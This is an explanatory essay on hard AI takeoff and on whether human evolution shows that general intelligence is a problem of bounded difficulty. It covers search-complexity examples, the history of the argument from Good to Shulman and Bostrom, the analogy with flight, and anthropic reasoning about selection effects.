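# Hard takeoff and the argument that general intelligence is a problem of bounded difficulty

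## What is a hard takeoff, and what would it mean for general intelligence to be a bounded problem?

A hard takeoff, also commonly called "foom", is a transition from roughly human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months. In a soft takeoff, the same transition takes years or decades.

One argument for expecting a hard takeoff starts from human evolution. Natural selection produced brains capable of science without any foresight, so some writers infer that an algorithm for general intelligence cannot be extremely hard to find and that engineers will find one too. With further premises, they conclude that AI could go quickly from modest ability to ability far beyond any person's. The evidence from evolution mostly concerns whether human-level AI is feasible, rather than how fast takeoff would be.

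### Speed and date

A takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, and neither point is sharp. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) define human-level AI as a system that matches or exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. They doubt that any machine will exactly match people in every domain, because software is already superhuman in many. A system that has only just reached human level in its weakest domains will therefore be well ahead in others. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines superintelligence as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

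The measured length of a takeoff depends on where one puts its start. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, points out that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year or two tend to define the term less strictly. The period from their "AGI" to superintelligence then looks longer than it would under a stricter definition.

People who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can still disagree about how fast things will change afterward. To illustrate this, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology. On a fast-takeoff view, AI that automates AI research leads to vastly superhuman AI within months. On a slow-takeoff view, the same feedback also needs automated factories and chip production, so the change takes years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no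 takeoff at all, with research going modestly faster or merely keeping up its old pace.

*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the words "slow" and "fast" conflate how smooth progress is with when it happens, and recommends "hard" and "soft" as less confusing terms.

Some forecasts are about when AI will reach a milestone, and others are about how fast it will improve afterward. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers the time until AI can take over coding or AI research, but not the later climb to superintelligence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a date, saying that an AI researcher better than the best human teams will likely arrive in 2027. The scenario *AI 2027* includes a claim about speed, since it goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence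 in a single year, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that AI with human-level generality will quickly lead to superintelligence, whenever it arrives.

### What engineers would have to find

An algorithm for general intelligence is a procedure that can perform nearly all cognitive tasks at a human level on feasible hardware. The hardware condition excludes, for example, a program that tries every possible answer to every question. Such a program might count as intelligent on an unlimited computer, but nobody could run it.

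The procedure can start without the competence and learn it. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman describes the goal as systems that can learn to perform almost any task that humans can. On this reading, the algorithm may be a short rule for learning, and nearly all of the system's knowledge comes from training. A newborn child knows no language or arithmetic but can learn both. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Bensinger and colleagues use as an example, shows the same split between learning rule and learned knowledge on a small scale. It began with no knowledge of how to play well and surpassed the best human players after days of training.

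Finding the learning procedure is a separate problem from running it until it has learned something. A procedure could be easy to find and still take enormous resources to train. This matters for takeoff as well as for feasibility. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* says that a soft takeoff could result from a learning algorithm too demanding for the available hardware, or from dependence on feedback from the real world, which arrives only in real time.

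### Difficulty as the cost of search

How "hard to find" the algorithm is depends on how many candidates a searcher must try before hitting one that works, and only a small part of the space of possible algorithms does. Computer scientists usually count only these trials because testing a candidate generally takes far more work than producing it, as Lehre and Oliveto (2017) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*.

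Imagine a panel of 100 switches, each either on or off, with one correct combination. If a single lamp lights only when every switch is right, a failed trial rules out one combination and reveals nothing about the others, so the search may need up to 2^100 trials, about 10^30. If each switch instead has its own lamp that lights when that switch is right, anyone can set the switches one at a time, in about 100 trials. Both panels have the same number of combinations and exactly one solution, but the second is much easier to solve because it shows partial success.

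Computer scientists call the one-lamp panel Needle, short for needle in a haystack. Their counterpart to the easy panel is OneMax, in which the searcher's score is the number of correct switches. They have analysed how a very crude imitation of evolution performs on each. The program keeps one string of n bits. At every step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. On OneMax the expected number of steps is of order n log n, according to *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014), or roughly a thousand for 100 switches. On Needle it is about 1.6 × 2^n, a result of Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer that *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) reports. For 100 switches that is about 2 × 10^30 steps, somewhat more than trying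 every combination would take.

These figures are a good guide to how many extra trials blind search needs. On the smooth problem, random mutation with selection needs only about ten times as many trials as a methodical person with a lamp on every switch. On Needle, the methodical person does little better than the mutating program, because only a successful trial gives any information. An engineer could beat evolution there only by knowing something about the answer from another source.

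Most problems lie somewhere in between. They are usually pictured as a fitness landscape, in which each candidate is a place and its quality is the height of the ground. A program that accepts only improvements climbs uphill, so it has difficulty getting past a valley to higher ground. Suppose there are n switches, and the score rises with each correct one until m remain, at which point correcting only some of those m lowers the score. The program must then flip all m in a single step, and the bounds that Lehre and Oliveto derive put the expected wait between n^m and about 2.7 times n^m steps. With 100 switches, the expected wait is one to three million steps for a valley three switches wide and at least 10^20 for a valley ten switches wide. The expected time depends far more on the width of the widest valley than on the length of the route.

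Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, had made a related point about building in stages. Finding the best assembly of many parts usually requires examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a designer can perfect subassemblies first and then combine them, the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage. On the panel, ten lamps that each cover a block of ten switches cut the search to at most 10 × 2^10 trials, or 10,240.

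### Non-hard and Hard Intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and they are easy to discover. A smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution finds one only by luck, on perhaps 1 in 10^1000 planets with life.

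The smooth world resembles the panel with a lamp on every switch, and the rugged world resembles the panel with one lamp. The match is not quite exact, because Shulman and Bostrom tie the shape of the path to the number of solutions, and the panels show that the two can vary independently. The easy panel has only one correct setting in 10^30, but a rare solution can be easy to find when partial progress is visible. The two scenarios are also extremes. A world where one living planet in a million produces human-level intelligence fits neither, and it would still matter a great deal for anyone using Earth's history to estimate how hard intelligence is to produce.

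*Hard Intelligence* treats Earth as a lucky case in which evolution produced intelligence. A full estimate of how much search this took would also count all the planets where evolution failed, which an observer on the lucky planet cannot see.

### Three senses of "bounded"

"Bounded" can mean that an algorithm for general intelligence exists. Human brains are nearly conclusive evidence that one does, assuming a feasible computer can do what a brain does. This holds even if Hard Intelligence is true, because one lucky success is enough to show that such an algorithm exists.

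Calling general intelligence a bounded problem can also mean that someone can find the algorithm within a known limit on effort, which is what "bounded difficulty" properly means. Evolution's success gives us such a limit only if Earth's history is a fair sample of how much effort the search takes, that is, if something like Non-hard Intelligence is true.

People who speak of a bounded problem often mean something even stronger, that engineers will find the algorithm soon. But a problem can have a known upper limit and still be impractical to solve. For the panel of switches with one lamp, a solution certainly exists and takes at most 2^100 trials to find. At a billion trials a second, the full search would take some 40 trillion years. An upper limit helps engineers only if it is within their reach, and that depends on their budgets, computers and ingenuity as much as on evolution.

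None of these senses of "bounded" includes takeoff speed. An algorithm for general intelligence could exist, require modest resources and be discovered next year, and a system running it could still stay near human level for decades.

### Where the ideas came from

The takeoff half of the argument is older than the evolutionary half. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea its classic form. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good called the result an intelligence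 explosion. He did not appeal to evolution, and thought that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought.

In 1976, the roboticist Moravec used evolution to argue that intelligence need not be as hard to build as people sometimes assume. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought animals did the same for intelligence. He argued that AI lacked computing power. He estimated that it had a million times less than intelligent nervous systems, and believed that electronics could close the gap in a decade.

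John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected within weeks. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he doubted that the field's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach it if somebody programmed them well enough. In his view, then, the field lacked the right algorithm but might already have the hardware. That possibility points towards a sudden takeoff more directly than Moravec's argument does, though McCarthy drew no such conclusion.

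The term "foom" belongs to a later debate, in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online in late 2008 about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. They later collected their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In a post titled "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would either stall or improve very quickly, with little room for anything in between. In 2012 Carl Shulman, who had contributed guest posts to the debate, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the evolutionary argument in numbered premises. They asked whether people, who could only have evolved on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, can treat that success as evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

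No one of these writers put forward the whole chain from evolution to hard takeoff in the works just described. Joined together, it runs:

1. Blind evolution produced human intelligence, and did so without extraordinary luck.
2. The search therefore has a ceiling on its cost, and engineers can afford that cost or find a cheaper route.
3. Engineers will find an algorithm for general intelligence before long.
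4. Once they have it, AI will gain ability in a sudden jump, or will begin to improve itself faster than people could.
5. Further improvements will not become hard so quickly that progress stalls near the human level. Evolution offers no precedent here, since it has produced nothing far above humans.

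## How does the argument go from blind evolution to human engineers?

### Moravec's comparison with flight

Moravec was confident about AI because evolution had produced animal intelligence with limited time and resources, and had to work upward through amino acids, proteins, cells, organs and whole animals. He described natural selection as a search that tries a great many possibilities, keeps the best and combines successes from separate lines. By his count, it took only two billion years to get from inanimate matter to a technological civilisation. He thought human culture searches in essentially the same way but much faster, because people exchange ideas and can predict the outcome of simple situations before trying them.

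Moravec also used the comparison with flight to argue that more power would make AI easier to develop. He wrote that early aircraft designers lacked an engine powerful enough for its weight, which made flight "heartbreakingly difficult", and gave Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example. With enough power, he argued, even a shingle will fly, and designers can learn the finer points of aerodynamics from experience with bad aeroplanes. Similarly, he expected that with enough computing power, AI researchers could run crude methods, compare them by experiment and use the resulting programs to help improve the next ones.

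This comparison depends on Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed and only needed faster machines. McCarthy called the claim "simply false", though he accepted that the shortest route to AI might well include the extra computing power. If he was right, AI researchers in 1976 still lacked the methods they needed (the wing, in this comparison), and faster machines alone would not have been enough.

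### Chalmers's two premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries. He added the condition that there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that stops people from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

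Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without prior intelligence or forethought. People have both, so they should be able to do the same much faster. An opponent can reply that evolution had something people cannot reproduce: superintelligent help, a non-mechanical process, an enormously complex history or a great deal of luck. Chalmers therefore added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but the first now excludes extraordinary luck as well as miracles. Biologists can be sure that human intelligence evolved even if they don't know how much luck it took, so the amended first premise is no longer an uncontroversial fact of biology.

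Chalmers thought the argument made at least a prima facie case. But he raised an objection from the history of AI up to 2010, in which every approach had proved surprisingly difficult and optimistic predictions had repeatedly failed. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The AI systems built since then have greatly weakened that objection.

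Chalmers uses evolution to support only the claim that AI will reach the human level. He expects AI to pass that level soon afterwards because people will probably build it by a method they can easily improve. His case for the further climb to superintelligence relies on Good's argument that better designers produce still better designers.

### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom split the inference into smaller steps and call the result the argument from problem difficulty. In slightly shortened form it runs:

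- 1′. Evolution produced human intelligence.
- 2′. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
- 3′. If it is non-hard for evolution, then producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- 4′. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
- 5′. Engineers will therefore produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

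They regard 1′ as well established and are willing to grant 4′, although 4′ assumes that people keep trying, so Chalmers's defeaters apply to it too. They question 2′ and 3′. Most of their paper is about 2′, which would be false if Earth was an extraordinarily lucky planet. They explain what 3′ would require but leave the evidence for it outside the paper's scope.

Shulman and Bostrom consider an alternative to premise 3′ in which engineers rerun the evolution of intelligence on computers. They find that a straightforward rerun needs far more computing power than a century of progress would supply. This makes 3′ more important to the argument, and they return to it, saying it might be easier to support on intuitive grounds.

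### From an existence proof to a limit on cost

Some participants in online AI forums make the stronger claim that because evolution produced human cognition despite its limitations as a designer, its success sets a strict upper limit on how difficult the same task can be for researchers. That limit holds only if Earth was not unusually lucky.

Suppose that evolution makes E trials on a typical Earth-like planet and succeeds on a fraction p of such planets. Repeating the process until it worked would then take about E/p trials on average. If engineers need a times fewer trials than evolution does, their expected cost is

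E / (p × a).

The history of life gives some idea of E, the effort evolution needed. The existence of human brains shows that p is greater than zero, but not how much greater. Premise 2′ amounts to the claim that p is not tiny, and 3′ to the claim that a is large enough to make the required effort feasible. E is an upper limit for engineers only if p is close to 1 and engineers search at least as well as evolution.

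The forum essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* accepts that evolution proves general intelligence is possible, but not that this limits how hard it is to design. It gives significant probability to the view that designing general AI from scratch is computationally intractable. On this view, as in Hard Intelligence, evolution succeeded on Earth only by extraordinary luck.

The essay's author still expects superhuman intelligence to be possible, because people can reverse-engineer the brain and then improve parts of it. This route does not depend on p, because neuroscientists can examine the brain however lucky evolution was to produce it. But the support for this argument comes from progress in neuroscience, and the argument would be just as strong if intelligence were almost impossible to evolve.

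### Engineers compared with natural selection

Engineers can probably search better than evolution because they can aim at intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a cleverer animal may need more energy or take longer to mature, and that an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, as in the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites. An engineer can reward intelligence alone, using tests that gradually become harder.

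Evolution is also wasteful and slow. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it doesn't exploit the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. In the essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky imagines a person who changes a strategy at random and waits through 768 rounds of testing to adopt a 3% improvement. This matches a standard estimate from population genetics that a mutation with advantage s takes roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N, or 768 generations for a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000. An engineer can adopt the same improvement as soon as a test confirms it.

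Engineers can also escape a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, but their advantage over evolution depends a great deal on how well they understand what they are building. On the panel of 100 switches, the mutating program needs at least 10^20 steps to cross a valley ten switches wide. A methodical person who tries every way of changing up to ten switches needs at most about 2 × 10^13 trials. Someone with a wiring diagram that shows which ten switches belong together needs at most 1,024. Planning without knowledge therefore reduces the number of attempts by a factor of about five million, and the diagram reduces it by a further factor of about twenty billion.

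Finally, engineers can copy a working part from an animal or a competitor's machine. They can also build things that evolution could not reach, because every ancestor of an animal had to survive and reproduce. McCarthy wrote in 1976 that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He was objecting to the idea that AI needs neural networks because animals have them, but his remark also implies that engineers have a wider range of designs to search.

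Evolution had some advantages over engineers. It tested animals in the real world, while engineers must either simulate an environment or use physical machines. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that rerunning important stages of evolution with robots in real time might take millions of years. But they doubt that engineers need anything so realistic, and think an artificial environment built to encourage abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Evolution also ran an enormous number of trials in parallel. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth.

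Engineers do not always need to understand what they build, just as evolution produced intelligence without understanding it. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, considers intelligence too complex to design by hand, in part because scientists know little about the high-level mechanisms that produce intelligent behaviour in the brain. But Hannun also notes that researchers in deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, typically cannot explain why one network design is more accurate than another. They try designs and keep what works, much as evolution does. This lets them build things they could not have planned, but they give up some of the foresight that was supposed to make them better than evolution.

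Hannun also doubts that researchers are as good at escaping local optima as the comparison suggests. They follow trends and keep refining existing models, so a whole field can get stuck on a design that is good but not the best. Shulman and Bostrom agree that engineers could run into dead ends, but think people are better than evolution at switching to a new approach.

The forum post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* is more sceptical. It grants that intelligence can plan, experiment, cross gaps and borrow solutions, but argues that both intelligence and evolution depend on "dumb luck" for anything truly new, and that making a mind much more intelligent would require that kind of discovery. Luck clearly plays a part in science, but the post doesn't measure how large a part. The post also asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules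 alone. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, did so in 2017.

### The charge of circularity

The argument is circular if 3′ rests only on a general faith in engineers. Shulman and Bostrom say that optimism about engineers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone who is optimistic enough doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search.

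The formula for the expected number of trials shows how much optimism that would take. Suppose engineers can run one billionth of the trials that evolution made on Earth. If evolution succeeds on nearly every suitable planet, engineers must be about a billion times as efficient as evolution. If it succeeds on one planet in 10^1000, they must be 10^1009 times as efficient. Learning that intelligence evolves easily would not help someone who thinks engineers are only a million times as efficient, because the search would still need a thousand times as many trials as they can run. It would also make no difference to someone who thinks they are 10^1009 times as efficient, because they would then succeed even if intelligence rarely evolves.

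Everyone in between, which is an enormous range, has reason to care about the evolutionary evidence. If premise 2′ is true, engineers need far less of an advantage than they otherwise would, and this reasoning isn't circular. We still need independent evidence of how large their advantage is, and the obvious place to look is problems that both evolution and engineers have solved.

The research group AI Impacts planned a survey of this kind. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists the questions, including how long engineers take to reach half the performance of evolution's best designs, then to match it, and then to double it. The group also wanted to know how quickly engineered designs improve around the point where they match evolution's, which bears on takeoff speed as well as feasibility.

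### How well have engineers matched flight?

Moravec wrote that people had far surpassed biological flight within a few decades of their first successes. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with ten machines on two measures. One is how far a flyer gets on a given amount of energy. The other multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, so that a heavy aircraft gets credit for the weight it moves. These are the group's central estimates for five of the twelve:

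| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

Whether animals or machines fly more efficiently depends on the measure. On one kilojoule, about a quarter of a food calorie, a monarch butterfly can fly about 350 kilometres and a Boeing 747 about two millimetres. If the measure also accounts for mass, the Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft, is about fifty times as efficient as the albatross. AI Impacts added the Zephyr to its list only in 2022. Without it, the albatross beats every machine listed and is between 1.7 and 7.7 times as efficient as the 747. The group considers this weak evidence because it looked at few cases and because neither the animals nor the machines were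 optimized for energy efficiency alone.

Engineers therefore took about a century to clearly overtake the albatross at moving weight efficiently, and they remain far behind the butterfly on distance alone. The sceptical post also cites manoeuvrability, which AI Impacts did not measure, since an eagle can catch prey on a mountain slope or in the sea. Other sceptics have named walking, bat echolocation and photosynthesis as things evolution does better. These comparisons also depend on the measure. For example, solar panels turn sunlight into usable energy more efficiently than plants do, but they do not grow from seed.

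Defenders of the analogy reply that engineers never needed to match birds in every respect. This is the main point of *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches risks from advanced technology. The essay argues that evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even where a crude one would serve human purposes. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, make movement harder and barely fit through the birth canal. A much longer childhood would give predators more time to strike. Evolution would therefore favour a compact brain that learns quickly, even if a huge, simple one could do the same work. On this view, the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that engineers need a complex design. The Wright Flyer, for example, flew even though it was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross at moving weight.

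The essay also includes data showing that the power-to-weight ratio of engines rose over time, and that powered flight arrived at about the point where it matched that of bird muscle. The author concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but engine power determined the decade in which it was invented. By analogy, AI might reach human level soon after engineers can train neural networks as large as the brain for as long as a human lifetime. An objector must name a property of the brain that AI needs and show that engineers will not reproduce it soon. The author thinks the ability to learn from few examples might qualify, but is not convinced.

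The example of flight supports Moravec's emphasis on power well, but it is a single case whose outcome everyone already knew. The author calls it weak evidence and would like to know whether flight is typical of attempts to engineer something that evolution had already produced. The choice of variable also matters, because engine power was clearly critical for flight in hindsight, while the author simply assumes that size and training time play the same part in AI.

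The analogy with flight is also limited because an aeroplane is useful even though it cannot perch, hover or feed itself, while human-level AI must by definition match people at nearly every mental task. The analogy is therefore better evidence for machines that greatly outperform people at some tasks and lag at others. According to the essay, AI might come in this form and could still transform the world.

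Aeroplanes' efficiency at moving weight rose about fifteenfold in some 85 years, from the Wright Flyer to the Boeing 747-400. This slow improvement does not favour a hard takeoff, but it is little evidence about what AI will do once it can improve AI, because aeroplanes do not design better aeroplanes.

### Easy to evolve and easy to design

Premise 3′ treats what is easy for evolution as a guide to what is manageable for engineers. Hannun gives two examples that complicate this. Flight evolved independently four times, in insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs, yet engineers did better by working from the principles of aeronautics than by copying nature. The wheel is simple to design, but biologists think it evolved only once, in the rotating tail that bacteria use to swim.

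The wheel is not a counterexample to 3′, because the premise covers only things that are easy for evolution. A counterexample would have to be easy to evolve and extremely hard to engineer, and multicellular bodies may come close. Hannun cites evidence that multicellularity evolved at least 25 times, but engineers do not normally make machines that grow from a single cell and repair their own tissue. This may be partly because they have found easier ways to get what they want from a machine. If so, engineers are again solving a different problem from the one evolution solved.

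Hannun thinks that human-like intelligence, unlike flight or the wheel, is neither simple to design directly nor highly convergent, meaning that evolution tends to reach it repeatedly. It has evolved only once, and he sees no other living species on the way to it. In 2021 he thought it was still unclear whether design or artificial evolution would be the easier route, or even a feasible one. He recommended more research into systems that evolve, including ones whose rules of mutation and selection can themselves change.

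Engineers can also build a system that learns, so Hannun's view that direct design is hard is not an objection to all engineering. He expected learning systems to need much greater scale and complexity, possibly by several orders of magnitude, before they became more general. The other half of his judgement, that evolution rarely produces human-like intelligence, is a bigger problem for the evolutionary argument. If it is right, 2′ is in doubt and 3′ loses its support.

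## Does our own existence show that intelligence is easy to evolve?

The most natural evidence for premise 2′ is that intelligence evolved on Earth, the only planet whose history we know in detail. If evolution almost never produced intelligence, its appearance here would seem a remarkable coincidence.

Shulman and Bostrom object that every evolved civilisation would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its planet, however rarely that happens. This would be true whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life, as in Non-hard Intelligence, or on 1 in 10^1000 of them, as in Hard Intelligence. The bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because observations can only come from places that have observers. Planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to report the failure.

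Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which also evolved on Earth. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would almost certainly have found themselves on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is good evidence that it is not that hard. This reasoning fails for intelligence, because any planet where people find themselves must have it, however hard it is to evolve. For the same reason, every earlier step or condition that people needed could also have depended on luck. Shulman and Bostrom's examples include the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems, the layout of the Solar System and even the laws of physics.

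The objection is only that our existence may be no evidence of whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Whether that is right depends on how we should reason from the fact that we are observers, and the two leading rules for doing this give answers that differ by a factor of 10^1000.

### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom explain the rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows how the experiment works, but nobody can see or contact anyone else. You see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

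Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among. Suppose that class includes everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000, or 1%. When you see that your room is one of the first ten, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, so its probability rises to 100/101, about 99%.

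If the class instead includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the odds stay even, because all of them are in your situation whichever way the coin landed. SSA has no rule for choosing the class, and philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence, other things being equal, for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, and the two factors cancel.

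| Rule | Before you see the room number | After you see a number from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of everyone created | Even odds | 100 to 1 for heads |
| SSA, class of people who know they are in rooms 1 to 10 | Not applicable | Even odds |
| SIA | 100 to 1 for tails | Even odds |

Shulman's slides give an example that makes SIA seem natural. A radio show tosses a coin, then calls one number from the telephone directory if it lands heads and 100 numbers if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because you were 100 times as likely to be called if the coin landed tails. SIA treats existing like receiving a call. A critic can reply that people who aren't called can notice that their phone didn't ring, but someone who never exists can't notice anything.

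### Applying the rules to evolution

If the reference class is "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings", SSA supports the objection to 2′. All members of the class come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether Non-hard or Hard Intelligence is true, so our existence does not change the odds between the two.

Under SSA, people can still learn from other parts of the evolutionary record. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with comparable observers. Finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis over the first by 100. A trait that people did not need in order to exist is therefore much better evidence than intelligence.

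SIA gives a very different result. Under SIA, we multiply the ordinary probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it whose situation we couldn't tell apart from our own, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Non-hard Intelligence produces about 10^1000 times as many planets with such observers as Hard Intelligence does, so someone who began with even odds should consider it about 10^1000 times as likely.

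Ordinary evidence could hardly affect that conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom imagine biological evidence that favours Hard Intelligence over the alternative by a factor of a trillion trillion (10^24), which would still leave odds of 10^976 to 1 in favour of Non-hard Intelligence. They write that a user of SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve in this sense.

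The self-indication assumption (SIA) can multiply the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve by a huge factor without changing a practical estimate nearly as much. Someone who gives even odds to intelligence evolving on every planet with life and to it evolving on only 1 in 10^1000 of them already expects it on about half. SIA raises that to nearly all, which only doubles the estimate. The factor makes a large difference only to people who began almost certain that intelligence is hard to evolve.

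### Is the conclusion too strong?

Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion on "seemingly almost a priori grounds". SIA nearly settles how easily intelligence evolves before anyone examines the biological evidence, even though this seems like a question for biologists.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. As the physicists prepare an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second is already a trillion times as likely. SIA also has trouble with infinity. If someone gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, SIA raises that probability to certainty.

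*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that the other rules are worse because they lead to the doomsday argument, which concludes from our early place in human history that humanity will probably end soon. Suppose that either 100 billion or 100 quadrillion people will ever live. You are certain to be among the first 100 billion in the first case and have a one-in-a-million chance of it in the second, so without SIA, finding yourself among them multiplies the odds of the smaller population by a million. SIA starts with the odds of the larger population multiplied by a million, so the two factors cancel, as in God's Coin Toss.

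The paper also uses a case that Bostrom devised, in which Adam and Eve are the only people alive and know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. They firmly decide to have one unless a wounded deer walks past their cave. If billions of people follow, it is extremely improbable that Adam would be among the first two. If he reasons without SIA, he should therefore confidently expect a deer. Bostrom accepts this result and says it involves no strange causation, but the paper calls it absurd.

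SIA can make people confident that a past event happened because it would have created more people, but it never makes them confident about a future chance event merely for that reason. The paper defends this difference by noting that historians also believe in improbable past events when these explain present evidence. That defence covers the evolutionary case, since the ease of evolving intelligence affected how many observers already exist.

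SSA can be presumptuous too. In another of the paper's examples, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans once lived. A philosopher who uses SSA tells them they must be wrong, because we would be unlikely to have been born so late if they were right. A narrower reference class avoids this conclusion, but according to the paper, it is arbitrary to exclude people just like us.

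These cases considerably weaken the case for SSA with a wide reference class. They give less support for accepting a factor of 10^1000, because the paper also says that nobody should be completely certain of SIA and that people should therefore take empirical evidence seriously. Doubt about SIA limits how far it can raise the probability of Non-hard Intelligence. Someone who gives SIA a 50% chance of being the right rule, and would otherwise give Non-hard Intelligence a 20% chance, reaches about 60% by averaging the two results. To reach 99%, they would have to be almost 99% sure of SIA.

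In an earlier abstract of their paper, Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument "emerges largely intact" after corrections for selection effects. In the published abstract, they wrote more cautiously that the objection from selection effects can be "wholly or moderately defused", depending on disputed questions about those effects, and that other challenges to the argument remain.

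### A rule that depends on the size of the universe

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a rule called Full Indexical Conditioning, under which our existence is evidence, but usually weak evidence. The rule developed from the statistician Radford Neal's Full Non-Indexical Conditioning, under which people use everything they know, including all their memories, and ask how likely it is that someone with exactly those memories exists.

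Brewer and colleagues use the example of a woman called Alice. Suppose there are N sites where life could arise, each with probability q of producing observers, and that any given observer has a tiny probability ε of being exactly like Alice. The chance that Alice exists somewhere is then about N × q × ε. Neal's rule uses only this probability, so it favours large values of q in direct proportion, much as SIA does. Brewer and colleagues split q into the chance of life and the chance that life leads to observers, and give every power of ten in each the same initial probability. Using Neal's rule, Alice can then be 99.9% sure, from her existence alone, that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand.

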